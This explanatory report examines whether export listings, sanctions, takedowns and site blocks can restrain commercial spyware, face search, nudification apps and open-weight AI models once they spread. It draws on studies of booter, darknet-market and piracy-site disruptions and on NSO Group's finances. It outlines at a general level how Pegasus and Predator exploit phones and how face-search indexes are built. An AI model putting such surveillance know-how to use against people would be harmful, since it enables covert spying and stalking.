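# Can governance still constrain an AI capability after it becomes freely available?

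## What "freely available" means for spyware, face search and AI models

Governments, regulators and technology companies have tried for years to restrain surveillance and AI tools that people could already buy or download. These include software that secretly takes over a phone, websites that find a stranger's other photos from a single picture, apps that make fake nude images, and AI models whose files anyone can copy. After diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first maker to many suppliers and users, such measures might reduce the harm or only move it from one supplier to another.

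The Israeli firm NSO Group sells its Pegasus spyware to governments. Pegasus was used in 2026 to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protest movement, according to Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026). Anyone can use face search. A user of the website PimEyes uploads one photo and within seconds sees pictures of similar faces from across the web, with links to the pages that hold them. The German price is €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day, according to Koever's *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces", 2026). A nudification tool turns an ordinary photo of a classmate into a fake nude. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight AI model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, can run it at home without asking permission.

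Commercial spyware is mostly conventional hacking software, not AI. The comparison includes it because governments and companies have tried nearly every available means of controlling it, so much of the evidence on efforts to control a capability after it has spread comes from spyware.

"Freely available" here means that people can get a tool without the permission of any one gatekeeper, though they may have to pay for it. The situations this covers vary widely, depending on how each tool works.

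### How commercial spyware works

Spyware has three main technical parts: exploits, an agent installed on the phone, and servers that control the agent (SHARE Foundation, *A Privacy Nightmare*, 2025). An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to get into a device. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the maker has not yet fixed, so even a fully updated phone is vulnerable.

Amnesty International, in *Inside Pegasus* (2026), reconstructed an attack from NSO's training and sales documents, which became public through a lawsuit by WhatsApp and its owner Meta. An employee of the government customer opens a dashboard and enters the target's phone number, often the only detail the system needs. Pegasus then probes the phone to learn whether it is on, whether it runs Android or iOS, which country it is in and which apps it has. It compares the number's country code and the phone's location with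 the customer's licence, which limits how many targets the customer may spy on and in which countries. If the licence allows the attack, the system picks an exploit that suits the phone. Some exploits need no action from the target (a "zero-click" attack), while others need the target to open a link.

Once the exploit has broken into the phone, the payload, which is the spyware itself, installs. It copies messages, photos, emails and stored passwords, and the operator can use it to switch on the microphone or get the phone's location. The data travel through relay servers that hide who is spying, then reach storage machines in the customer's country.

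Predator, a rival product from the Intellexa group of companies, relies almost entirely on links that the target has to open. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator*, an analysis of leaked company files, describes how opening the link loads an exploit for the phone's web browser, and the exploit then downloads the spyware.

Customers of NSO and Intellexa buy something closer to a service than a machine. Any update from Apple or Google can close the flaw an exploit depends on, and the vendor then has to supply another exploit. An NSO department registers new email accounts, domain names and servers for each customer, apparently paying for many of the servers in cryptocurrency, and a support centre monitors customers' systems day and night. Amnesty International concluded that Pegasus "cannot operate without NSO Group's ongoing involvement". Amnesty campaigns against the spyware trade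 and draws on a Pegasus product description from 2018, but the Intellexa files support a similar conclusion. In a 2023 training video, an Intellexa instructor connects to a live customer system through TeamViewer, an ordinary commercial remote-control program. Intellexa had bought seven TeamViewer licences in June 2021, and Amnesty's internet scans found seven likely Predator customers around September of that year.

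Vendors also use up many exploits. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*, Intellexa alone is behind at least 15 of the 70 zero-day exploits that Google's threat analysts have documented since 2021. Those 70 are only some of the zero-days that attackers used in that time.

### How face search works

A face search company starts with a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and copies the photos it finds, along with the address of each page. Software then locates the face in each photo and converts it into a vector, a list of numbers, so that two photos of the same person produce similar vectors. The company stores the vectors in an index. When a customer uploads a picture, the software converts that face the same way and returns the stored photos whose vectors are most similar.

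Face search ranks images by similarity, so the results can include look-alikes. The name usually comes from the page where a matching photo appears, such as a staff directory or a local news story. Clearview AI, an American company, holds tens of billions of mapped images and sells access to public and private clients that work in criminal law enforcement or national security, according to the summary of the British Upper Tribunal's appeal judgment in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

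Face search needs a steady supply of new photos to stay current. Faegre Drinker's legal note on the same case, *Decision of the UK Information Commissioner's Office Tribunal on Clearview AI* (2025), describes the database as "vast and growing rapidly". If the crawler stopped, the index would miss every photo posted afterwards. But adult faces change slowly, so a five-year-old index would probably still find most people who had a photo online five years ago.

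### Four degrees of availability

Spyware like Pegasus is the hardest of these tools to get. Vendors sell it mainly to governments, at government prices, and a private citizen can't simply sign up. Still, no single body controls the trade. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries that take part in the spyware market, and a government that one vendor turns away can try another. Spyware also requires a continuing supply of new exploits, new servers and technical support.

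Face search is open to the public through a few websites. PimEyes advertises itself as "available for everyone", and FaceCheck.ID invites visitors to "Find People Online by Photo". Clearview uses the same basic method but sells only to law enforcement and national security clients, so availability depends on whom each company chooses to serve, not on the technology. A public site needs an up-to-date index, web hosting and a way to take payments.

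Nudification tools come as many interchangeable apps and websites. Like a face search site, each one needs a host, a payment channel and some way for customers to find it. But because users can switch to another, an authority may have strong control over each tool and still have very little control over the capability.

Open-weight models exist as files on an unknown number of machines. Anyone who has the files needs only a computer and electricity to keep running the model.

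A restricted tool can also become freely available, because an exploit is a file that can be copied. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three groups of users during 2025. A surveillance vendor's customer used it first, then a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and finally criminals operating from China used it to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not establish how the kit changed hands. Customers of a Turkish vendor and suspected Russian state hackers both used DarkSword, another set of iPhone exploits, according to Help Net Security's *DarkSword*. Schneier's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) reports that a version of DarkSword leaked onto the internet a week after researchers identified the exploits.

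Phone updates limit both leaked tools, so neither leak gave the public a permanent equivalent of Pegasus. Coruna does not work on the latest version of iOS, and Schneier judged that people who regularly update their phones are safe from DarkSword. But this protection takes time to spread. Apple fixed one of the main flaws Coruna relies on in January 2024, and the criminals were still exploiting it at the end of 2025, presumably because enough people had not updated. Google's analysts also warn that several groups now have the techniques and can adapt them to newly found flaws.

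A stolen exploit kit loses most of its value over a year or two, and a copied face index would lose value more slowly. A copied model file doesn't lose any, because it will still work the same way in ten years, though newer models may outclass it.

### Why continuing inputs matter to the law

A firm that must keep finding exploits, renting servers, paying engineers and collecting fees has to keep dealing with other people, some of whom live where a court or ministry can give them orders. The secretive firm Intellexa, for example, ran its support on TeamViewer and its internal meetings on Microsoft Teams. A supplier or intermediary that many users depend on and the law can reach is a chokepoint. By acting on one, an authority can interrupt something the tool still needs, even after the capability has spread and without finding every user.

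This works only if authorities can reach the supplier and the supplier is hard to replace. Clearview has no presence in the United Kingdom (Tivey and Manson, 2025, *ICO v Clearview AI*), and a businessman from Georgia now owns PimEyes. When operators pay for anonymous servers in cryptocurrency, authorities have fewer intermediaries to give orders to. If a tool needs only a home computer to keep running, there is no supplier to cut off, and authorities can target only the people who use it and the places that distribute new copies.

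These are the instruments that authorities and companies have used so far, and who holds each:

- The US Commerce Department can place a firm on its Entity List, after which anyone supplying it with American goods or technology needs a licence that the department usually refuses. This is an export listing. The department blacklisted the Israeli spyware maker Candiru in 2021, as Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, recalls.
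- The US Treasury can impose financial sanctions, which freeze a person's or firm's assets and forbid Americans to deal with them.
- Prosecutors can charge the people behind a tool, and journalists and researchers can expose them.
- Phone and messaging companies can sue a vendor that attacks their users, as WhatsApp sued NSO, and they can issue security fixes that close the flaws its exploits use.
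- Data protection authorities can fine a company for misusing personal data and issue a deletion order, which requires it to stop processing the data and erase them. In May 2022 the British authority fined Clearview £7.5 million, a penalty still under appeal in December 2025, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).
- Legislatures, courts and governments can limit the buyers, by restricting what police, border and intelligence agencies may purchase or use.
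- Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores, and national regulators can block a service in their own country. Apple removed the Italian spyware UltraMob, which posed as a customer support app, after six months on its store, as The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026) relates.
- Web hosts and payment processors can cut off a site, either on their own initiative or under legal pressure.
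- Legislatures can ban a type of product outright, whoever makes it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images.

Most of these measures act on a supply that must be renewed. Sanctions cut a vendor's funds, security fixes make its stock of exploits useless, and a deletion order targets a face-search index. Limits on buyers instead reduce demand, and in principle they could bind a police force regardless of market conditions.

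### Futility and friction

One of two common starting expectations among people who study this record is that control after diffusion is futile, because demand persists and new suppliers appear to meet it. Cisco Talos' *The growth of commercial spyware* reports that exposed spyware companies often rebrand or merge with others, as when Intellexa absorbed the failing firm Cytrox. UltraMob came from a previously unidentified vendor, according to Osservatorio Nessuno's *UltraMob* (2026). Face search also reached the market despite restraint by the largest companies, as start-ups such as PimEyes and Clearview gained momentum while big technology firms held back (Michigan Public, 2023). In December 2025, Google's threat analysts wrote that spyware vendors "continue to operate unimpeded", as quoted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have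 been allegedly targeted* (2025).

This evidence shows that suppliers survive. It is much less useful for estimating how many people they would have harmed if nobody had interfered, and a vendor can stay in business while serving fewer customers at a higher price.

The other expectation is that friction prevents much misuse, especially casual misuse. On this view, much harm comes from people who act on impulse with whatever is at hand. Many of them won't bother if the tool costs more, takes longer to find or carries some risk of exposure, so a measure can be worth having even though determined people still get around it.

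There is some evidence that friction hinders even professional attackers. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, a broader tally that also draws on other researchers' public reports. Several of the attacks on phones had to chain three or more flaws because manufacturers had strengthened their defences. Attacks through web browsers fell below 10 percent of the total. The analysts take this as a sign that hardening works, though they add that attackers have also become better at hiding. Yet this was the first count in which they attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. Friction also seems to have pushed vendors toward new methods. Amnesty International links the growing cost of true zero-click attacks to the rise of infection through online advertisements, and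 Smalley reports that Candiru's spyware reached devices used by at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists that way.

These examples concern firms with engineers and government money, which are the least likely to give up. The claim about casual misuse concerns someone who wants to identify a stranger from a photo taken on a train, and who can currently do so by ticking a few boxes and paying €32.90. The two camps differ mainly over how much of the harm such people cause and how many of them would look for another site if the first one closed.

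## How to tell whether an intervention reduced harm

The futility view and the friction view disagree about how many people stop using a tool when a supplier closes, how many switch to another supplier, and how long either effect lasts. There are few good measurements of these effects for spyware and face search. Better ones exist for some other illicit online markets, mainly websites that sell cyberattacks, darknet drug markets and film piracy sites. The same methods apply just as well to surveillance and AI tools, though the numbers may differ.

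### Compliance, access, use and harm

When an authority announces that a measure worked, it may mean that the target complied, that the tool became harder to get, that people used it less, or that fewer people were harmed. Often some of these happen without the others. Suppose a regulator orders a face search site to block visitors from one country, and the site does so. Visitors can get around the block in a minute with a VPN, which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else, so access has hardly changed. If the extra minute deters half of them but they switch to a rival site, total use stays the same. If the people who give up were mostly looking for their own photos, while the stalkers persist, use falls but harm hardly decreases.

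Harm can also fall without compliance. A spyware vendor may ignore a sanction entirely and still lose customers who don't want the association.

Evidence of reduced use is harder to get than evidence of compliance, and evidence of reduced harm is harder still. A regulator knows whether a company paid its fine, and anyone can test whether a site still loads. Measuring use requires traffic data or a trace left by each use. Measuring harm requires victims who know what happened to them, and people whom a stranger has identified through face search often don't know. The best takedown studies measure use, and none measures harm directly, though a count of attacks comes fairly close because every attack has a victim.

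### Net reduction

Net reduction is the fall in use that remains after subtracting displacement:

net reduction = (expected use − observed use at the target − use displaced elsewhere) ÷ expected use

Expected use is the use the target would have had without the intervention. Suppose a nudification site would have had 100,000 users this month, but after an authority acts, 20,000 people still use it and 50,000 have moved to other sites. The other 30,000 stopped, so the net reduction is 30 percent. The authority could truthfully announce that the site had lost 80 percent of its users, although most of them moved to other sites. The 30 percent also applies only to this site's users, so if the site had half the market, the whole market shrank by 15 percent.

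Effects also fade. Suppose expected use stays at 100,000 people a month, or 1.2 million monthly uses over a year. If the 30 percent reduction shrinks evenly to zero over six months, it averages 15 percent. The measure then averts an average of 15,000 uses a month, or 90,000 in all, which is 7.5 percent of the year's total.

Expected use and displaced use are hard to observe. Expected use is the use that would have occurred without the intervention, so researchers have to estimate it. Displaced use spreads across sites that may be unmonitored, and missing some of it makes the intervention look more effective than it was. A researcher who found only 30,000 of the 50,000 people who moved to other sites would report a net reduction of 50 percent.

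### Detection bias

An intervention can also change how much of the activity outsiders can see. Suppose 20 operators run the same spyware, and a research group that scans the internet for their servers detects 12 of the operators. After sanctions, the vendor disguises the servers better, and the scans detect only six. The group's count has halved, although all 20 operators are still active.

Dividing each count by the detection rate would correct the error, since 12 ÷ 0.6 and 6 ÷ 0.3 both give 20. But researchers rarely know the rate, especially just after operators have changed their methods, and the result is sensitive to it. If the rate had dropped only to 45 percent, six sightings would mean about 13 operators, a real fall of a third. Counts of Predator servers before and after American sanctions could be misleading for the same reason.

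Delayed data can produce a similar illusion. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute used buyers' reviews to estimate sales on AlphaBay, a drug market that police closed in 2017. Sales seemed to decline in the weeks before the closure, probably because buyers often post reviews days or weeks after a purchase and many had not yet done so when the market closed.

The usual defence is to use several sources that would go wrong in different ways.

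### Estimating what would have happened

An interrupted time series is one of two common ways to estimate what use would have been without an intervention. Researchers collect regular counts from the same market over a long period, fit a model that accounts for the underlying trend and seasonal variation, and extend it past the date of the intervention. The estimated effect is the gap between the model's projection and the actual counts. If use had been growing by 1 percent a week, a return to its old level ten weeks after the intervention would still leave it about 10 percent below the projection. The main weakness of this method is that it attributes to the intervention the effects of anything else that happened at the same time.

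Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. The researcher measures how much use changed among people affected by the intervention, then subtracts the change over the same period among people it affected less or not at all. This removes the effect of anything that changed use equally in both groups, such as a holiday or a new product. The method assumes that use would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the intervention, which the researcher can partly check by comparing their earlier trends. Economists have used this design to study Italy's temporary block of ChatGPT.

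### Police action against DDoS-for-hire sites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, to people with no technical skill. Teenagers have used them to disrupt online school exams, and players to knock opponents out of online games. The booter market resembles the markets for public face search and nudification. The sites are cheap and interchangeable, many customers are casual, and each site needs a domain name, hosting and a way to take payment. But DDoS attacks leave traces that outsiders can count.

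*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) uses two counts of attacks by booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The first comes from decoy servers run by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. Many booters use reflection attacks, sending small forged requests to badly configured servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. The decoys look suitable for these attacks and record the victims' addresses. The second count comes from the running totals of attacks that many booters display as advertising, which the centre had collected every week since November 2017. Operators could inflate these totals, but the figures varied the way real counts do and dipped in the same weeks as the decoy data.

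The researchers compared the decoys' records with partial logs from one booter, Webstresser. The decoys had recorded 97 percent of its attacks of three common types, but only a third of its probable reflection attacks overall.

The researchers fitted an interrupted time series model to weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019. Attacks dropped significantly below the expected level five times, each time close to a police operation, a court case or the closure of a forum.

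- In December 2018, just before Christmas, the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. Attacks ran 32 percent below expectation for ten weeks.
- In October 2016 the forum HackForums closed the section where booters advertised, after its owner had a phone call with an FBI agent. Attacks stayed 30 percent down for 13 weeks.
- In April 2018 police took down Webstresser, the biggest booter of its day, and arrested its alleged administrators in four countries. Attacks fell by 21 percent, for three weeks.
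- The other two drops followed court sentences. Attacks fell by 40 percent after the October 2018 sentencing of a man behind Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. That was the deepest fall of all, but it varied widely between countries and other disruptions were under way at the time. The researchers concluded that news of sentences has no consistent effect.

To produce these estimates, the researchers looked for periods when attacks dropped and then matched them with events. With more than a dozen candidate events in under three years, some matches could be coincidences, but the pattern across countries makes that less likely. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but not significantly in Russia. They more than doubled in the Netherlands, presumably in revenge, because Dutch police had led the operation.

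The 2018 seizures also appear to have produced a real case of detection bias. From March 2019 the growth in attacks recorded by the decoys levelled off, while the booters' own totals kept climbing. Drawing on separate research into booter communities, the researchers believe operators were moving from reflection attacks to botnets, networks of hijacked machines that send traffic straight to the victim. The decoys do not record those attacks, so anyone relying on them alone would have overestimated the seizures' effect.

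From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts, shown only in the UK, that warned people searching for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. During 2017, attacks had been rising in both Britain and the United States, with trend lines sloping upwards at 3.2 and 5.3 respectively on a common index. During the campaign, the American slope steepened to 6.8 while the British one flattened to −0.1. This comparison follows the logic of difference-in-differences, with the United States as the comparison group. The researchers think the adverts mainly deterred people who had never bought an attack. Counting a site's lost customers would have missed this effect, because these people never became customers.

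*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, reports that the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. But British attacks started rising again within months of the campaign's end, and similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results.

Another intervention was PayPal's shutdown of accounts linked to booters. A 2017 analysis by Ryan Brunt and colleagues, summarised by Collier and colleagues, found that only 11 percent of customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Even so, vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators.

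Vu and colleagues studied a much larger operation. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then working, and police in the US and Britain arrested seven people. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized another 13 domains. Some of the researchers had worked with the police on the operation. They also hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, so they could count the people who still tried to visit. They counted attacks using four datasets: two separate networks of decoys, alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the attack totals reported by the booters.

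Of the 48 seized booters, 25 came back, with a median delay of 19 hours, and most of them used almost the same name. The revived sites received 80 to 90 percent less traffic than the seized sites had. Anyone who looked only at these figures would have judged the operation a great success.

The attack counts were much less encouraging. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent and recovered within about six weeks. In NETSCOUT's data, for example, weekly reflection-type attacks fell from roughly 100,000 to 70,000 before rebounding. Part of the fall may have been seasonal, since attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four datasets also show a significant dip in December 2021, when there was no comparable operation. The researchers suggest that new booters took over the customers, or that users found other services and methods. The May 2023 seizures had no clear effect in any dataset, and all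 11 booters seized returned after a median of 42 hours.

The last column of the table roughly estimates the share of a year's attacks averted. It multiplies the fall in attacks by the number of weeks it lasted and divides by 52, which assumes that the fall was constant and that attacks were not otherwise growing that year.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Share of a year's attacks averted | Source |
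|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% | Collier and colleagues |
| Police take down Webstresser, 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 1.2% | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 6.2% | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 49 domains, 2022 | 20–40% | 6 weeks at most | 2.3–4.6% at most | Vu and colleagues |
| Authorities seize 13 domains, 2023 | no clear effect | – | about 0 | Vu and colleagues |

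In theory, four actions a year as effective as the HackForums closure would keep attacks 30 percent lower all year. The May 2023 result suggests that the effects of repeated takedowns don't simply add up.

Police have continued anyway, seizing another 53 DDoS-for-hire domains in April 2026, The Hacker News reported. In an earlier round, Polish police arrested four administrators, several of whom had run sites that American authorities had already seized, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*.

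Attack counts may miss some slower changes. Of the booters seized in December 2022, 23 never returned, and two of their operators openly gave up, offering their source code or domains for sale or looking for freelance work. Vu and colleagues also read posts on HackForums and found that users no longer tended to describe booters as legal or ignored by the police, as they had five years earlier. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), the researchers' own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that turning booters from easy tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals would already be a win. The data are compatible with this friction view but don't show that the change has happened.

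### Closures of darknet drug markets

Darknet markets are websites that people reach through software that hides their location. Buyers pay mostly in Bitcoin, whose transactions are public. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used records of 133 million transactions to follow 31 markets, most of which sold drugs, from June 2011 to July 2019. Chainalysis, a company that employed several of the paper's authors and whose analyses police use in investigations, had grouped the Bitcoin addresses into probable users. By the end, 24 of the markets had closed. Police raided nine, the administrators of 12 disappeared with their users' money, and three shut voluntarily.

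After a closure, total trade across the markets dropped and then recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three. Five days after a closure, the number of regular users trading on another market was 85 percent of the estimated number who would have kept trading had their market stayed open. On average, about two thirds of those who migrated went to the same market.

People who stopped were mostly small traders. The median user who migrated had exchanged about $3,900 in Bitcoin, compared with about $390 for the median user who did not. A net reduction in users can therefore overstate the reduction in activity. If the 30,000 people who stopped in the nudification example had each done a tenth as much as the 70,000 who continued, the number of users would have fallen by 30 percent but activity by only about 4 percent.

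The recovery figures measure how quickly trade returned to its previous course. The study had no comparison group, so it could not estimate how much larger the markets would have grown without the closures. It also tracked only Bitcoin, so a closure that pushed traders towards another currency would look like a fall in trade.

Online drug markets recover more slowly when measured by the number of sellers instead of money. *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) examined Operation Onymous, a large police action against many markets in November 2014. According to Collier and colleagues, it found that the operation reduced the number of active dealers, and to a smaller extent consumption, for around two months, with no long-term effect. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* applied an interrupted time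 series to 39 markets and found 627 fewer sellers after Onymous and 910 fewer after the closure of Evolution, the largest market, which was not part of that operation. Both figures count sellers' aliases, so a dealer who starts again under a new name is counted as one seller leaving and another arriving.

The more recent evidence points to quick recovery. After police closed the drug market Archetyp in June 2025, sellers reappeared on forums within hours, proved their identities to former buyers and began moving to two other markets, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market*. That account does not measure how much trade came back.

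### Blocking one piracy site or many

British courts have ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. In 2012, six providers with 98 percent of the market blocked The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site. They blocked 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The blocks did not remove any pirated films from the internet. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared the three waves using a commercial panel of people who had agreed to let software record their browsing.

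Everyone in Britain faced the same blocks, so the researchers had no unaffected group to use as a comparison. They instead compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had hardly used them. In the raw averages for the 2014 wave, monthly visits to paid streaming sites rose from 1.0 to 3.2 among the 122 heaviest users, and from 1.5 to 2.2 among the 19,525 people who had visited the blocked sites at most once a month. The second group's rise of 0.7 approximates how much the heaviest users' visits would have grown without the blocks. The remaining 1.5 visits are a rough estimate of the blocks' effect on the heaviest users. The paper's actual estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to 7,095 of the panel's 24,620 people.

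The Pirate Bay block mostly sent users to other file-sharing sites and VPN services, and the researchers found no lasting increase in legal viewing. The 19-site block raised visits to legal subscription sites by about 8 percent among the people it affected, and the 53-site block raised them by 7 to 12 percent. After the 53-site block, people also visited the remaining piracy sites less. The researchers think people who lose one site can switch to another they already know. When most of the sites they know are blocked, they have to search for a new one, learn to use it and risk malware, so some find Netflix less trouble.

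The result for legal viewing is fairly convincing, because heavy and light users had followed similar trends before the 2014 blocks. The trends differed for the remaining piracy sites, where heavy users were already cutting back, and the researchers decline to say how large the blocks' effect on those sites was. The panel covered only three months after each wave of blocks, so people may have found new piracy sites later. The project was based at Carnegie Mellon University's entertainment research programme, which receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association, though the researchers say they worked without the association's oversight.

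Later findings are mixed. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes a 2024 paper by three of the same researchers and a new co-author, which again found that blocking increases legal viewing. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes a separate study in which blocks cut internet traffic, and presumably piracy, while paid video services gained little. These findings are compatible, since some people who lose a piracy site may watch less.

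### What made effects larger or longer

Blocking more piracy sites worked better, but the number of sites seized is a poor guide to how well booter takedowns work. The FBI seized 15 domains in 2018 and 49 in 2022, yet the effect of the 2018 seizures seems to have lasted longer, probably because they closed two of the three biggest booters. In 2022 the two biggest, with over half of all self-reported attacks, survived. The police had left one booter alone because both its hosting and its domain were outside the United States. The difference in duration may be smaller than it looks, since the two studies used different models and Vu and colleagues describe the recovery times as about the same. Market share isn't a sufficient guide either, since the effect of closing Webstresser lasted three weeks.

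Making suppliers harder to find seems to help more. HackForums hosted no attacks, but customers compared booters in one of its sections, and closing that section had the longest-lasting effect in the table. Danaher and colleagues think something similar happened with piracy, where many of the blocked sites only linked to films stored elsewhere. They also cite earlier research that found a 15 percent rise in book sales after a private company got pirated copies taken down and removed from search results. Darknet traders are better protected against this because their forums survive the closure of any one market and they can prove their identity to old customers.

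An intervention's effect also depends on how committed the users are. Three quarters of the people who tried to visit the seized booters went to only one of them, and about 2 percent of visits came through public proxies that hide the visitor's address. Most of these visitors were not careful criminals with alternatives ready. Regular darknet traders had far more to lose by stopping, and most had moved elsewhere within five days. On this evidence, measures against face search and nudification sites, whose customers are mostly ordinary people, should work better than measures against spyware vendors, whose customers are governments.

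Effects tend to last about as long as the pressure. British attacks stayed flat while the adverts ran and rose again afterwards. Sweden's music sales rose by 36 percent for six months after a law made it easier to pursue people who shared files, then returned to normal when enforcement slackened, according to the same summary by Danaher and colleagues. This favours cheap measures that an authority with a small budget can keep running, such as adverts and removals from search results, over one large operation every four years.

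## Export listings and export licences against spyware vendors

Most police takedowns of booters and drug markets lost their effect within weeks, but an export listing stays in force until the government lifts it, and maintaining it takes few resources. The best-documented listing of a spyware vendor is the US listing of NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, in November 2021. Investors valued NSO at about $1 billion in 2019, and in 2025 it sold for a few tens of millions. The listing probably contributed to that fall, but NSO suffered other setbacks in the same months, some of them before the listing.

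### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the Entity List. A committee chaired by Commerce, with members from the Defense, State and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. The committee can list a firm without a court ruling if it finds that the firm has taken part, or poses a significant risk of taking part, in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. According to the Bureau's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), it listed NSO and a second Israeli vendor, Candiru, because foreign governments had used their spyware against officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers.

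Firms may stay unlisted even after the committee votes to list them. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved listing more than 100 Chinese firms, including the AI developer DeepSeek, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Anyone supplying a listed firm with items subject to American export rules needs a licence. These are broadly American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, plus some foreign products with enough American content. Services themselves mostly fall outside the rules, though many involve handing over software or technical data. For NSO and Candiru the requirement covers every such item, without the usual exceptions, and the bureau reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses them unless the applicant persuades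 it otherwise. Douglas Jacobson, an export lawyer interviewed for Vice's *US Sanctions Could Cut Off NSO From Tech It Relies On*, said the rule covered everything from Microsoft office software to server racks.

The rule restricts exports to the listed firm. It doesn't freeze the firm's assets or forbid anyone to lend to it, invest in it or buy from it. NSO could legally keep selling Pegasus to all its foreign customers, and Jacobson said the listing did not stop it selling to American police either. DAWN, a human rights group, says the listing effectively limits NSO's business with American agencies. That may be right in practice, since few officials want to buy from a blacklisted firm. Jacobson also expected some foreign companies to treat the listing as a warning and stop dealing with NSO, although no law required them to.

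A listed firm can ask the committee to remove it, and the committee then considers whether the firm has stopped the conduct that put it on the list.

### NSO Group from the listing to 2026

NSO entered this period heavily in debt. In 2019 two of its founders, Shalev Hulio and Omri Lavie, bought the firm from an American fund with backing from Novalpina Capital, a London private equity firm. Novalpina borrowed $500 million for the purchase and placed the debt in a holding company above NSO, according to *Battle over future of spytech firm NSO* (Cheslow, 2022), which drew on hundreds of pages of Israeli court papers. NSO's revenue was then around $250 million a year.

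The credit rating agency Moody's cut NSO's rating by two levels in November 2021, to eight levels below investment grade, and expected the American restrictions to slow sales, according to Globes' *Moody's* (2021). An NSO loan with a face value of over $300 million traded that month at 70 cents on the dollar, already a record low. By mid-December buyers were offering 50 cents, according to Al Jazeera's *NSO Group explores shut down of its Pegasus spyware unit, sale* (2021). NSO could not service its debts and had to ask its lenders for forbearance.

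NSO's owners and lenders then fought over sales of its spyware, Pegasus. Berkeley Research Group, the consultancy managing the majority stake for Novalpina's investors, wanted to halt sales to "elevated risk" countries until NSO had reviewed them properly, citing the need to fix the problems that had led to the blacklisting. The lenders' lawyers complained that this approach had "foreclosed the Company from accepting any new customers" and worsened its cash shortage. In January 2022 an American firm, Integrity Labs, offered to invest $300 million, take control and limit sales to the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but the deal never happened.

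In June 2022 several newspapers reported that L3Harris, an American defence contractor, was negotiating to buy NSO's hacking technology. A White House official objected that such a deal would raise serious security concerns, and L3Harris ended the talks within weeks. The Record reported that lenders including Credit Suisse foreclosed on NSO's parent company in 2023. They transferred the shares to a Luxembourg company owned by Lavie.

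The only figures for what followed come from WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO. *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* reports that, according to chief executive Yaron Shohat and company documents, NSO lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, had $5.1 million left in the bank and was spending about $10 million a month. If it spent at that rate throughout 2024, its revenue was roughly $108 million, less than half the $230 million it had expected for 2021. NSO had a reason to look poor, because the court was deciding how much it should pay. In Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*, people familiar with the company credited Lavie with bringing it close to balance and even into slight profit. They were talking while NSO was being sold, so they had a reason to make it look healthy.

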